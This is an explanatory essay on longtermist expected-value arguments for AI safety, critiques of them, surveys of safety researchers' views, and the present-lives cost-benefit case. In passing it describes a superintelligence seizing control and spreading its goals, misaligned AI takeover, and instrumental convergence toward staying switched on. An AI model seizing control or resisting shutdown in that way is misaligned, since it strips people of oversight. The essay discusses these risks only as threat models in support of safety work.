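# Expected-value and longtermist reasoning in the case for AI safety

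## The longtermist argument for putting AI risk first

AI safety research aims to prevent advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, above all irreversible harm. One of the best-known reasons for treating it as urgent is the longtermist argument, which concerns people who do not exist yet. Humanity's future could be very long and populous, and a disaster with advanced AI could end it or ruin it permanently. Supporters of the argument conclude that even a tiny reduction in the chance of such a disaster protects more lives, in expectation, than almost anything else the same money could buy.

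An act is better "in expectation" than another if it has a higher expected value, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A rescue attempt with a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving 5,000 people has an expected value of five lives. That is more than saving three people for certain, even though the attempt saves nobody 999 times out of 1,000.

Longtermism, as Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) define it in *Essays on Longtermism*, is roughly the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Strong longtermism, as Greaves and Tarsney describe it in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, is the stronger thesis that the most important thing about our actions is their effect on the far future. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, and existential risk is the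 chance of one. The second part of that definition matters for AI because humanity could survive forever under a machine tyranny and still lose its potential.

### From Bostrom to AI safety

The argument's modern form comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003) considered the lives that humanity forgoes by settling space late. It concluded with the maxim "Minimize existential risk!", because humanity would forgo far more lives by never settling space than by any delay. The paper mainly addressed utilitarians, especially total utilitarians, who hold that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing, whoever has it. Ten years later Bostrom estimated the value of a small reduction in risk. In the same year Nick Beckstead argued from broader moral assumptions that humanity's general path over the coming millions and billions of years matters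 most.

These ideas drew interest in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and impartial reasoning to find the ways of doing most good. William MacAskill, one of its founders, said in an interview with 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers organisation, that he attended the seminars in 2012 and 2013 for Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of machines far more capable than people. The organisation itself came to give the same advice, and its *The case for reducing existential risks* argues that civilisation's first priority should be to survive. The New Republic's critical article *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* also traces the outlook back to Bostrom's concept of existential risk, and calls it the "parlor philosophy of choice" of a certain Silicon Valley set.

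*The Case for Strong Longtermism*, a 2019 working paper by MacAskill and the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves, is the standard academic statement of the argument. They imagined a philanthropist, Shivani, who has $10,000 and wants to do as much good with it as possible. They argued that her best options are the ones with the best expected effects on the far future, and that funding AI safety may be one of them.

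### The argument as a product

Suppose that a catastrophe has probability *p*. If it does not happen, *V* lives lie ahead; if it does, none do. The expected number of future lives is then (1 − *p*) × *V*. Safety work lowers the probability by some amount Δ*p*, which raises the expected number to (1 − *p* + Δ*p*) × *V*. Subtract one from the other and what remains is the value of the work:

**expected lives saved = Δ*p* × *V***

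To this product the argument adds a rule: work out the figure for every option, and choose the option with the largest.

The probability of catastrophe, *p*, is no longer in the formula, but it still limits Δ*p*, because work cannot remove more risk than exists. Someone who puts the whole risk at one in a million cannot also believe that any programme will cut it by one in a hundred thousand. Δ*p* equals *p* × *f*, where *f* is the share of would-be catastrophes that the work averts. If the risk is 0.1% and a programme averts one would-be catastrophe in a hundred, it reduces the risk by 0.001 percentage points. People can therefore dispute *p*, *f* and *V*, as well as the rule.

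An AI catastrophe might still leave a heavily populated universe. Greaves and MacAskill describe a superintelligence that seizes control and settles the stars in pursuit of its own goals, and a dictator who uses AI police and an AI army to make an ideology permanent. In such cases, *V* is the difference in value between two populated futures, which can't be calculated by counting their inhabitants.

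The effects of most acts fade or become impossible to predict, so it is unclear why anything done today should still matter in a million years. In 2019 Greaves and MacAskill called this the "washing-out hypothesis" and regarded it as the most serious objection to their view. They answer that some states of the world tend to last once entered. Extinction is one, since humanity would not evolve again. Survival is another, because they expect humanity to last a very long time if it gets through the present dangers. An AI system that controls the world can also copy its code, and its goals with it, for as long as hardware exists. Anyone who changes the odds between such states before the world enters one therefore affects the far future, without relying on later events to carry the effect forward.

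### Two published calculations

Bostrom's calculation of 2013, which Kruus (2025) sets beside its relatives in *Axiological Cluelessness*, uses a deliberately low figure for *V*. It leaves out space settlement and digital minds and assumes only that humanity stays on Earth for another billion years. A billion people at a time, each living a century, would come to 10¹⁶ lives (a one followed by sixteen zeros). Bostrom then supposed a reduction in risk of one millionth of one percentage point. A percentage point is 10⁻², and a millionth of that is 10⁻⁸, so

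10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸,

or a hundred million lives. Beckstead's version runs on years instead of lives: with an expected 10 billion years of civilisation ahead, cutting a risk by one in a million adds 10,000 years.

Both calculations assign a value to a reduction in risk without showing that anyone can achieve it. The 10⁻⁸ figure is an assumption that isn't tied to any specific project or cost.

In the 2019 paper, Greaves and MacAskill took *V* to be 10¹⁵, which follows from a 1% chance that civilisation lasts the billion years until Earth becomes uninhabitable, at ten billion people per century. They then supposed that $1 billion of well-targeted grants could reduce the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 0.001%, or 10⁻⁵. Multiplying the two gives 10¹⁰ lives saved in expectation, at about ten cents each. If the effect scales in proportion to spending, Shivani's $10,000 saves 100,000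 lives in expectation. The same sum given to the Against Malaria Foundation, at the $3,500 per life they quote, saves about three.

When Greaves and MacAskill revised *The case for strong longtermism* in 2021, they dropped the quadrillion lives and the $10,000 gift and instead used three estimates of *V*: a main estimate of 10²⁴, a low estimate of 10¹⁸, and a restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ that gives no weight to space settlement or digital minds. The paper has since become a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, and the well-known figure of 100,000 lives comes from an early draft.

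The revised paper keeps the 0.001% figure and, unlike the earlier version, shows how it was derived. It reports that expert judgement tends to put the probability of existential catastrophe from superintelligent AI at 1–10%; the median answer in one survey of 352 AI researchers was 5%. The paper adopts 0.1% as a highly conservative floor and estimates that $1 billion would avert at least 1% of the catastrophes that would otherwise occur, which gives the 0.001%. It also makes similar calculations for pandemics and asteroids, and compares all of them with malaria nets at $4,000 per life saved.

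| Expected lives saved per $100 | *V* = 10²⁴ | *V* = 10¹⁸ | *V* = 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Further asteroid detection | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Malaria nets (near-term effects only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

In the right-hand column, which takes the most cautious view of the future's size, only AI beats the nets. The nets easily beat asteroid detection and narrowly beat pandemic preparedness. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence for the AI row. Astronomers can count asteroids and price a telescope survey, but the 1% share of AI catastrophes averted per billion dollars is the two philosophers' own estimate. The result in this column therefore depends on the least well-supported input.

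AI safety still leads by a wide margin. For it to only match malaria nets in that column, $1 billion would have to lower the probability of catastrophe by no more than about one in 400 million. If the money still averts 1% of catastrophes, the probability of catastrophe would have to be about one in four million. The conclusion therefore holds even if the risk is ten or a hundred times smaller than Greaves and MacAskill think, provided the other inputs stand. Much of the dispute is instead about whether the work helps at all, how much a reduction in risk protects, and whether the expected-value rule still makes sense when the probabilities become very small.

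The two left-hand columns raise a different worry. Estimates of the future's size differ by so many powers of ten that the largest scenario dominates the expected total. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, a 0.01% credence that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10³² lives to that total, while a 50% chance that there will be no future people only halves it. They understood that this makes the case seem to depend on tiny credences in speculative futures, and gave the smaller estimates for that reason.

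Their figures also depend on when they wrote. In 2021 they counted Open Philanthropy, a funder close to effective altruism, as the only major foundation with AI safety and policy as a key focus, and put its spending there at under $30 million a year. They called this neglect crucial to the argument, because additional money usually achieves less as a field's funding grows. They were not sure that strong longtermism would hold in a world that already spent a tenth of its income on such work. Greaves and Tarsney conclude more generally that the standard arguments establish only a minimal longtermism, about the value of a little more effort now, while many longtermists and many of their critics have something more sweeping in mind.

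### Three claims inside the argument

People who argue over the longtermist case often conflate three claims that can each be true without the others: that one should maximise expected value, that future people count equally, and that AI is the largest risk.

Maximising expected value is a rule for choosing under uncertainty, and even a health service that cares only about its present patients can follow it. Conversely, Greaves and MacAskill worded strong longtermism so that it does not presuppose the rule. They argue that their conclusion holds under moderate risk aversion, but grant that they may need a controversial assumption about how to treat very small probabilities. In a *Summary* of their paper, Thornley distinguishes the claim that far-future effects matter most to how good our options are from the claim that they matter most to what we should do. A person could accept that funding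 AI safety has the best expected results and still deny any obligation to fund it.

The claim about future people is an ethical one. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley state it as the principle that the moral importance of what happens does not depend on when it happens. This principle greatly affects how much the far future counts. If we discount wellbeing by even 1% a year, everything after the first century makes up only about 37% of the total in an endless future with a constant population.

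But extinction counts as a loss of 10¹⁵ lives only if, besides giving future people equal weight, we accept that it is good for additional happy people to exist, as total utilitarians do. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only if it is so for particular people, and creating happy people is not in itself a gain. Someone who holds this view can care as much about a child born in the year 3000 as about one born today, and still see no loss in that child's never existing. Bostrom calculated that, on such a view, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the roughly six billion people then alive, assuming none of them would have lived to enjoy the settlement of space. Preventing it would then be very important but not completely dominating, in the same range as addressing poverty and disease. Greaves and MacAskill reply that AI is partly an exception. If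 a populous future is coming anyway, how well its inhabitants live will depend on the goals of the AI systems that control it, and that can matter on most person-affecting views.

The general longtermist argument does not establish that AI is the largest risk, which is an empirical claim. Bostrom's 2003 maxim does not single out any particular danger. A longtermist who thinks engineered pandemics are more likely to end civilisation, or easier to prevent, should fund biosecurity. A person can also accept the claim about AI without accepting longtermism. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the case for preventing catastrophes, including those from AI, does not depend on longtermism. The present-lives case gives AI risk priority for the sake of people alive today, without counting future generations.

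Critics dispute every factor in the product. On *p*, some think the published estimates of catastrophe from AI are far too high. On *f*, the main objection is cluelessness, the claim that nobody has an adequate basis for judging whether an act's total long-run effects are good or bad. On *V*, Kruus doubts that anyone can know whether the far future will be good on balance. Other critics point out that surviving one danger protects an enormous future only under the time of perils hypothesis, the hypothesis that existential risk is high now but will become very low if humanity survives the near future. Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden, who outline their own chapter in Tremlett's *Summary thread* (2025), question whether extinction deserves priority over smaller catastrophes from which the population might never recover. The objection to the rule is that it leads to fanaticism, the claim that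 for any sure finite good and any probability above zero, a large enough good at that probability is better.

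## How many AI safety researchers accept the argument

Many critics of AI safety believe that longtermism drives the field. The claim reached a much larger audience in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, published a resignation post that set off an online panic. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), millions of people learned that week that leading AI researchers routinely estimate the chance of human extinction. Some commentators then discussed the beliefs of the people giving the warnings. No published survey seems to have asked AI safety researchers whether they accept the longtermist argument, so the evidence on both sides is indirect.

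### The outside charge

Josh Marshall, a journalist who writes mostly about American politics, admits in Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’* that he lacks the knowledge to judge how dangerous AI is. He is troubled that so many of the people who predict catastrophe belong to three overlapping communities: the effective altruists, the longtermists and the rationalists, a subculture that prizes rigorous reasoning and worries a great deal about extinction. He calls the popular versions of these ideas "absurd and nonsensical" but adds that AI could still be dangerous.

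*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a 2025 position paper from AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that examines how automated systems affect people, is mainly about priorities. AlgorithmWatch accepts that future people matter but objects to the expected-value calculation because, it argues, the calculation lets the far future outweigh any harm to people alive now and leaves human rights out of the comparison. Work on present and distant harms could in theory inform each other, but AlgorithmWatch thinks genuine dialogue is impossible while longtermist frameworks dominate. As evidence of that dominance, it points to money and political access. For example, Open Philanthropy ran a fellowship that placed Max Katz with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the US Senate's work on AI policy.

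Torres (2026), a philosopher who used to belong to the movement, makes the most sweeping version of the charge. In *AI Safety, Explained*, Torres argues that AI safety grew out of a plan to replace humanity with something grander. On this account, Bostrom and like-minded thinkers hoped that advanced technology would create a posthuman species and fill the universe with digital minds, but they soon realised that it could also destroy everyone. A ban would have prevented the utopia as well as the danger, so writers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky set out to make superintelligence safe instead.

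Torres then argues that if an existential catastrophe is defined as anything that prevents the posthuman utopia, and an "aligned" AI as one that causes no existential catastrophe, then an aligned AI is one that brings the utopia about. Torres concludes from this that the field's ultimate aims are "broadly pro-extinctionist". The history may be right about the founders, but the definition doesn't show what other people want. Killing everyone is an existential catastrophe on any definition, and someone can try to stop AI systems from doing it without having any opinion about posthumans.

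Torres limits the charge to AI safety "as traditionally conceived", and knows that tradition well. In *The Media Is Failing Us* (2026), Torres describes being an active member of the movement from 2009 to 2019. This is useful testimony about those years, but many people have joined the field since. Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru also coined the acronym TESCREAL for the beliefs they have in mind, with the last three letters standing for effective altruism and longtermism. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the label is informative at all.

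### Belief, money and motive

Longtermism could shape a research field in several ways. Researchers might accept its premises, or reject them but be paid by a funder who accepts them. They might also give the longtermist argument as their own reason for doing the work.

A researcher's moral views, reasons for working on AI safety and source of funding need not go together. Someone who thinks that people in the year 3000 matter as much as people today may still have chosen the field out of fear for her own children. A doctoral student can accept a grant from Open Philanthropy without having any opinion on settling the galaxy.

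The evidence on funding is limited. AlgorithmWatch reports that Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The figure comes from a 2023 overview, and without knowing the field's total spending, we can't tell how much of the field depends on this funder. The field probably depended on it heavily in 2021, when Greaves and MacAskill could find no other major foundation with AI safety as a key focus.

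Other funders have appeared since, including some that AlgorithmWatch itself mentions. OpenAI has launched grants for research on the safety of superhuman systems. A coalition of governments, companies, venture capitalists and philanthropists backs the UK's Alignment Project. Supporting such a project doesn't commit a government to longtermism. Longtermist funders may still shape the field without changing anyone's views, because they decide which projects can hire. Nobody has published a current figure for their share of the funding.

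### Surveys of safety researchers

Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, describe the researchers themselves in the most detail, though the survey is now more than two years old. Their company, AE Studio, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers in April 2024. It recruited nearly all of them through a post on LessWrong, an online forum used by rationalists and AI safety researchers, and offered to donate $40 for each eligible response. The respondents included people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Redwood Research. Most were under 30, and 18% said they led or helped lead an alignment organisation.

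One reader suspected that the survey had mainly attracted junior people with time to spare. AE Studio answered that about 80% of the respondents had funding for their work and about 75% had been doing it for more than a year. Recruiting on LessWrong seems a more important source of bias. Its readers are more likely than other safety researchers to have come across the longtermist argument, so recruiting there would probably overstate support for it.

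But AE Studio did not ask this group about longtermism. It gave them personality tests, a questionnaire on moral values, and statements about alignment research to agree or disagree with. The respondents scored low on traditionalism and high on compassion, and varied widely in how much they valued liberty. More than 60% supported pausing AI development or slowing it dramatically. We can't tell from these answers what they think about future generations, because a compassionate person may care only about people alive today, and fear of being killed by AI is reason enough to want a pause.

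AE Studio's survey didn't ask about longtermism directly, but it did test patience by having respondents choose between smaller sums of money soon and larger sums later. They were unusually willing to wait. AE Studio remarked that this makes sense for longtermist thinkers, but it makes equal sense for anyone with savings. Preferring a larger payment next month has little to do with how much weight a person gives to people who will live in a thousand years.

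Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed a broader group. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors of papers at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and received 111 responses, a rate of 10%. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, and most of these came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge. Everyone rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). On these five, the safety researchers stood well apart from the others. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.)

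| Average rating, 1 to 5 | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Some AIs may have a welfare of their own that we should care about | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

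The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one seventh, so only seven of them appear to have rated the statements, which is far too few to represent the field.

None of Field's nine statements concerns longtermism. The widest disagreements are about matters of fact: how near AGI is, how dangerous it would be, and whether an off switch would work. Someone could agree with the safety researchers on all of these, and fear AI, without being a longtermist.

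Field drew the statements from 42 interviews in which another researcher, Vael Gates, had presented AI experts with the standard arguments for existential risk. Field used a language model to extract the main objections and turned the top nine into statements. Most are about whether the danger is real, near or controllable, and none is about the value of future people. This suggests, though only weakly, that these experts didn't understand AI safety as a bet on trillions of unborn lives, since some of them would presumably have objected to the bet. The evidence is weak because Gates's way of presenting the arguments may have steered them.

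Concern about catastrophe extends well beyond safety researchers. Of all Field's respondents, 77% agreed with the last statement in the table. Yet 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea, basic to AI safety theory, that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. Many experts evidently worry about catastrophe without having studied the safety literature, though those who knew least about it also worried least.

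### The "lukewarm" effective altruists

AE Studio ran a second survey at the same time, of about 250 effective altruists, and this one did ask about longtermism. About 25% agreed that longtermist causes should be the movement's primary focus, while about 45% disagreed. About 30% agreed that they had a positive view of its shift towards such causes, and about 35% disagreed. AE Studio described the respondents' feelings towards longtermist causes as "lukewarm". As a group, they rated global health and animal welfare as more promising than AI risk. They also overestimated support for longtermism, predicting that more than 40% of the community would agree with each of the two statements.

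AE Studio limited the second survey to people who were active in some cause for more than five hours a week and were not doing technical alignment work, which left out the effective altruists most likely to put AI first. The result is easy to mistake for a finding about alignment researchers because AE Studio published the two surveys together.

The EA Survey's researchers, who run a much larger poll of the movement, disputed the result even as a description of effective altruists. In their data, the most engaged members gave the highest priority to AI risk and biosecurity, as did the more than 500 respondents who worked for effective altruist organisations. They also thought AE Studio's question was ambiguous. A person may call a cause "promising" because it is still undeveloped, and can call every cause promising without deciding which should get the money.

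The EA Survey has also asked about longtermism directly, by having respondents rate a strongly worded statement that our impact on the very long-term future is the most important consideration in doing good. Responses leaned towards agreement overall, but one group tended to agree and another tended to disagree. AE Studio replied that its own respondents were also highly engaged, and that different questions naturally get different answers. The EA Survey is the better guide because it has more respondents and clearer questions. Its results show a movement split over longtermism, with the most committed members leaning towards it.

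Even effective altruists who rank AI risk first do not necessarily accept longtermism. The EA Survey's researchers use "longtermist" as shorthand for a group of causes, and note that people may disagree about those causes for reasons other than longtermism, such as how much they trust speculative evidence. A reader asked AE Studio whether the effective altruists it surveyed saw AI safety purely as a longtermist cause or expected a catastrophe soon. AE Studio replied that its questions could not settle this.

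AE Studio noticed that the causes that received the most funding matched what its respondents thought effective altruists believed more closely than what effective altruists actually believed. It suggested that large funders such as Open Philanthropy care much more about existential risk than the wider movement does. If that is right, critics can't infer the movement's beliefs from its grants, and it would be even riskier to infer the beliefs of an alignment researcher who simply needed a grant.

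### The leaders in 2026

The most recent survey covers a more influential group. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in existential risk and AI safety, polled the people due to attend. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%.

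The organisers also asked where the community should direct more or less of its resources, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Respondents most favoured work to prevent people from using AI to seize lasting power, which 43 of the 59 wanted to expand. "Better futures" work, which aims to make the long-run future good rather than only ensure there is one, averaged +0.51. Work on takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14.

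The support for "better futures" work is probably the strongest sign of longtermist belief in any of these surveys, because the work makes little sense to someone who doesn't care about the far future. But it isn't evidence that this belief is why respondents work on AI safety. A person who sees a 25% chance of extinction or disempowerment within a lifetime has an obvious reason to work on the problem, whether or not they are a longtermist.

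One respondent's comment comes close to the outlook that Torres describes. This person did not count it as disempowerment if humanity deliberately handed power to a successor species that kept many of our values. Others read the question differently, and one thought that permanent disempowerment might not make the future bad. These few remarks from a group of 59 show that some of the field's leaders hold such views, but not how common the views are.

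The guest list also matters. One critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with a particular cluster of ideas, and guessed that this cluster represents about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. Another named five other groups that care about existential risk, including academic machine-learning researchers and campaigners for a pause in AI development. An attendee replied that about half of these groups were decently represented. The organisers warned that most people who work on existential risk have already concluded that it deserves their attention.

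### What researchers publish

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, studied papers instead of people. They worried that the public had come to see AI safety as concerned only with extinction, and that this would drive away researchers who care about safety for other reasons. They acknowledged that the focus on existential risk has close ties to effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism, but called the relationship "quite complex".

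They searched two large indexes of research, Web of Science and Scopus, on 1 November 2023. A paper qualified if its title, abstract or keywords contained a term for AI or machine learning, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a term for some stage in a system's life, such as design, training or removal. This produced 2,666 papers. They found another 117 by tracing citations from eleven influential papers on AI safety. They then discarded papers that were not mainly about AI, were not clearly about making it safe, or applied only to one narrow domain. This left 383 papers, about one in seven.

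Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted these papers by eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled data that makes a classifier unreliable. The next largest dealt with a lack of monitoring and included research on how a model reaches its outputs. The smallest dealt with "undesirable behavior". Its most cited papers are the closest to the classic fears about superintelligence. One is about whether an AI system would let people correct it, and another is about what happens when a system can rewrite its own code. Extinction is not one of the eight types, so the classification does not show how many papers are about it.

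The search favoured ordinary engineering papers. "Robust" is a standard word for statistical methods that tolerate bad data, and many papers that use it have no connection to the community that Torres and AlgorithmWatch criticise. That community publishes much of its work as preprints or on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, a related site for alignment research. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh left out the forums and covered preprints only through the citation search, as they acknowledge. They make a good case that AI safety in the broad sense is much larger than longtermism, but the papers they found are poor evidence of what the smaller community believes.

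Readers can't infer an author's reasons from a paper's subject either, because a longtermist who is worried about the next billion years and an engineer who wants a reliable medical scanner could write the same paper. Berg and colleagues found that the alignment researchers they surveyed were most enthusiastic about evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves, and interpretability, the study of how it works inside. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh count interpretability among the immediate, practical concerns of safety research.

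Researchers who write about extinction may leave the ethics aside. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a technical agenda about existential risk, says in its preface that arguing for existential safety as "an overriding ethical priority" is not its main goal. To its authors' knowledge, no earlier technical agenda had discussed existential risk from AI explicitly and at length. Perhaps researchers at the time did not need longtermism to justify their work, or perhaps they accepted it and saw no place for it in a technical document.

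### Estimates of who would accept extinction

Some people in the AI industry would reportedly let AI replace humanity. Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they expect AI to be "morally superior to humans". He estimates that another 5% or so accept it on evolutionary grounds, reasoning that AI will be fitter for survival and that almost every species dies out eventually. His estimates appear in AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), an essay arguing that utilitarians at AI companies endanger humanity.

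These are Critch's own estimates, and the essay describes no survey behind them. They concern AI professionals in general, not safety researchers. They also concern a different belief, since people normally use the longtermist argument to explain why extinction must not happen. Some total utilitarians might accept replacement by happier machines, but a person can think AI morally superior without being a utilitarian. AI Frontiers nevertheless cites the 10% as a sign that utilitarian reasoning is common among the industry's leaders, although the estimate covers all AI professionals.

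The rest of the essay's evidence about people is mostly biographical. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded two of effective altruism's central organisations, is now a strategist at Anthropic, and effective altruists have held leading alignment posts at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Given these connections, many people who make decisions about AI safety must be familiar with longtermist ideas, but this doesn't show that the ideas determine their decisions. By the essay's own admission, it is also possible that none of the people it names favour human extinction.

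Among AI researchers at large, extinction is rarely the main worry. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* is based on 3,718 answers to the open question "What worries you most about AI?" About 3% of respondents raised existential risk, with similar shares in universities and industry. A larger group worried about controlling or aligning future advanced AI, and a much larger one about how people use AI once it leaves the lab. This 3% is not comparable to Critch's 10%, because researchers who take extinction seriously may worry more about something else, and those who would welcome it have no reason to list it as a worry.

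### Asking the researchers directly

A survey could fairly easily measure how many AI safety researchers hold longtermist beliefs by asking whether they agree with the EA Survey's statement about the very long-term future. Finding a fair sample is harder, because there is no register of AI safety researchers. AE Studio reached them through a rationalist forum, Field mostly through one fellowship, and the summit's organisers through their own invitations. A better survey would also have to include academics who work on robustness or interpretability and have never visited LessWrong.

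Motives are harder to measure, because most people have several and may not know which one matters most. It would help to ask researchers whether they would stay in the field if they were convinced that humanity would last only another century, whatever happened with AI. Those who would stay don't depend on the longtermist argument, even if they accept it. Researchers could also be asked whether they would stay if the chance of an AI catastrophe this century were one in a million. At that probability, AI would be less of a danger to people alive today than many ordinary risks, so those who stayed would probably be motivated by how large the future could be.

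## The case for AI safety that counts only people alive today

Some safety researchers have said they would do the same work without the longtermist argument. In *Simplify EA Pitches to “Holy Shit, X-Risk”*, Nanda (2022), who had recently joined Anthropic, describes working full-time on AI safety while being "highly skeptical of total utilitarianism" and caring much more about people alive today than about the distant future. Nanda thinks these disagreements with longtermists make almost no difference to what anyone should do, because believing that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within one's lifetime is enough to justify the work.

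The present-lives case is that if an AI catastrophe is likely within decades, the deaths of people now alive are reason enough to prevent it. Counting only those people lowers *V* in the product Δ*p* × *V* from Greaves and MacAskill's most cautious figure of 10¹⁴ to about eight billion.

With so many fewer lives at stake and their other inputs unchanged, $1 billion spent on AI safety saves 80,000 living people in expectation. That is $12,500 each, about three times the figure they quote for malaria nets. If the risk is 10% instead of their minimum of 0.1%, the same billion saves eight million people at $125 each. AI safety matches the nets on cost per life saved when the risk is about 0.3%, far above the one in four million that was enough with 10¹⁴ lives at stake. Counting only people alive today avoids a disputed ethical claim, but it makes the case depend much more on the facts about AI.

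### What a government would pay

Governments already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying this year by one in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death, on average, so economists say the value of a statistical life is $10 million. US agencies mostly infer this value from the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs, and use it to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost.

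Suppose a programme cuts the risk of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points. In a population of about 340 million Americans, that saves 340,000 lives in expectation. At $10 million per life, the cut is worth $3.4 trillion.

Carl Shulman, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, and the Oxford philosopher Elliott Thornley make a stricter version of this calculation. They consider any catastrophe that kills at least five billion people, so an American's chance of dying in one is at least five in nine. They assume the government pays immediately and the benefit arrives ten years later, and they use the highest discount rate and the lowest value of life in the official ranges. Adding these assumptions to the example one at a time shows how much each matters.

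| Assumption added | Value of a 0.1-point cut in risk |
|---|---|
| All 340 million people would die; $10 million per life | $3.4 trillion |
| Only five in nine would die | $1.9 trillion |
| The benefit comes in ten years, discounted at 7% a year | $960 billion |
| $7 million per life | $670 billion |

Shulman and Thornley use a slightly smaller population and get $646 billion. They expect their package of measures to cost less than $400 billion over the decade, so it passes the test. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans alive in 2025, and that share alone is worth more than the package costs.

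The calculation depends on the risk being substantial. Shulman and Thornley take their risk estimates from the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at 10% from AI and 3% from engineered pandemics, and the chance of full-scale nuclear war at 5%. If these estimates are right and the risk is spread evenly over the century, an American has about a 1% chance of dying in one of these catastrophes within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

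The argument also needs measures that work, and the evidence that they would is thin. To defend the 0.1-point reduction in risk, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit what we know, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar and think 0.5 points is more realistic. If they use that figure and less cautious assumptions about discounting and the value of life, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost. But by their estimates, 0.5 points is over a quarter of the decade's total risk, which is a lot to expect of one package.

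Of the roughly $320 billion in spending that Shulman and Thornley itemise, at most $10 billion goes to AI safety and governance, and nearly all the rest goes to defences against pandemics. They don't say how much each part would reduce the risk. But if a reduction of 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, $10 billion spent on AI would pay for itself by lowering the risk by about one in 65,000. On Ord's figures, that is about one 700th of the decade's risk of AI catastrophe.

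### The limits of the cost-benefit test

The $3.4 trillion in the example is the most a government should pay for a particular reduction in risk, not a budget for AI safety. A government applying the test would fund the cheapest ways of reducing risk first and stop when another dollar would buy less than a dollar's worth of safety.

The method is also unreliable for large risks, because the value of a statistical life is estimated from people's choices about small ones. By the same arithmetic, removing a 10% risk of extinction would be worth $1 million to every American, or $340 trillion in all. That is about ten times what the country produces in a year, and people couldn't pay it, however much they wanted to live.

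The estimate also depends on timing. At a discount rate of 7%, the $3.4 trillion shrinks to about $450 billion if the benefit is thirty years away. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) argues that a higher risk of extinction makes people more impatient and less willing to pay for long-term projects, including projects that would prevent extinction. People who expect to die can still invest for children who will outlive them, but extinction would leave nobody to inherit. A government that takes its discount rate from its citizens' behaviour could therefore do less to prevent extinction as the risk rises.

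### AI compared with malaria nets and pandemics

A programme can easily pass the US government's cost-benefit test and still be a poor choice for a donor. The government will pay millions of dollars to save an American life, while the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2022 that its recommended programmes saved a life for about $4,500. Counted worldwide, Shulman and Thornley's package would save at least five million lives in expectation, at up to $80,000 each. If the package reduced the risk of catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points, the cost per life would be $16,000. A donor who wants to save as many living people as possible should therefore prefer GiveWell's programmes to the package as a whole.

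AI safety alone may do better. Eli Lifland, in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* (2022), estimated that it saves the life of someone alive today for about $375, compared with $1,000 for preventing pandemics and $1,250 for preventing nuclear war. For the AI figure, Lifland used Ord's 10% risk and an old guess by 80,000 Hours that an extra $100 million a year would reduce that risk by a hundredth of its size, and assumed the spending would last 30 years. The pandemic figure is even rougher. Lifland took an estimate of $104,167 per life, which the original paper described as conservative, and cut it by a factor of about 100.

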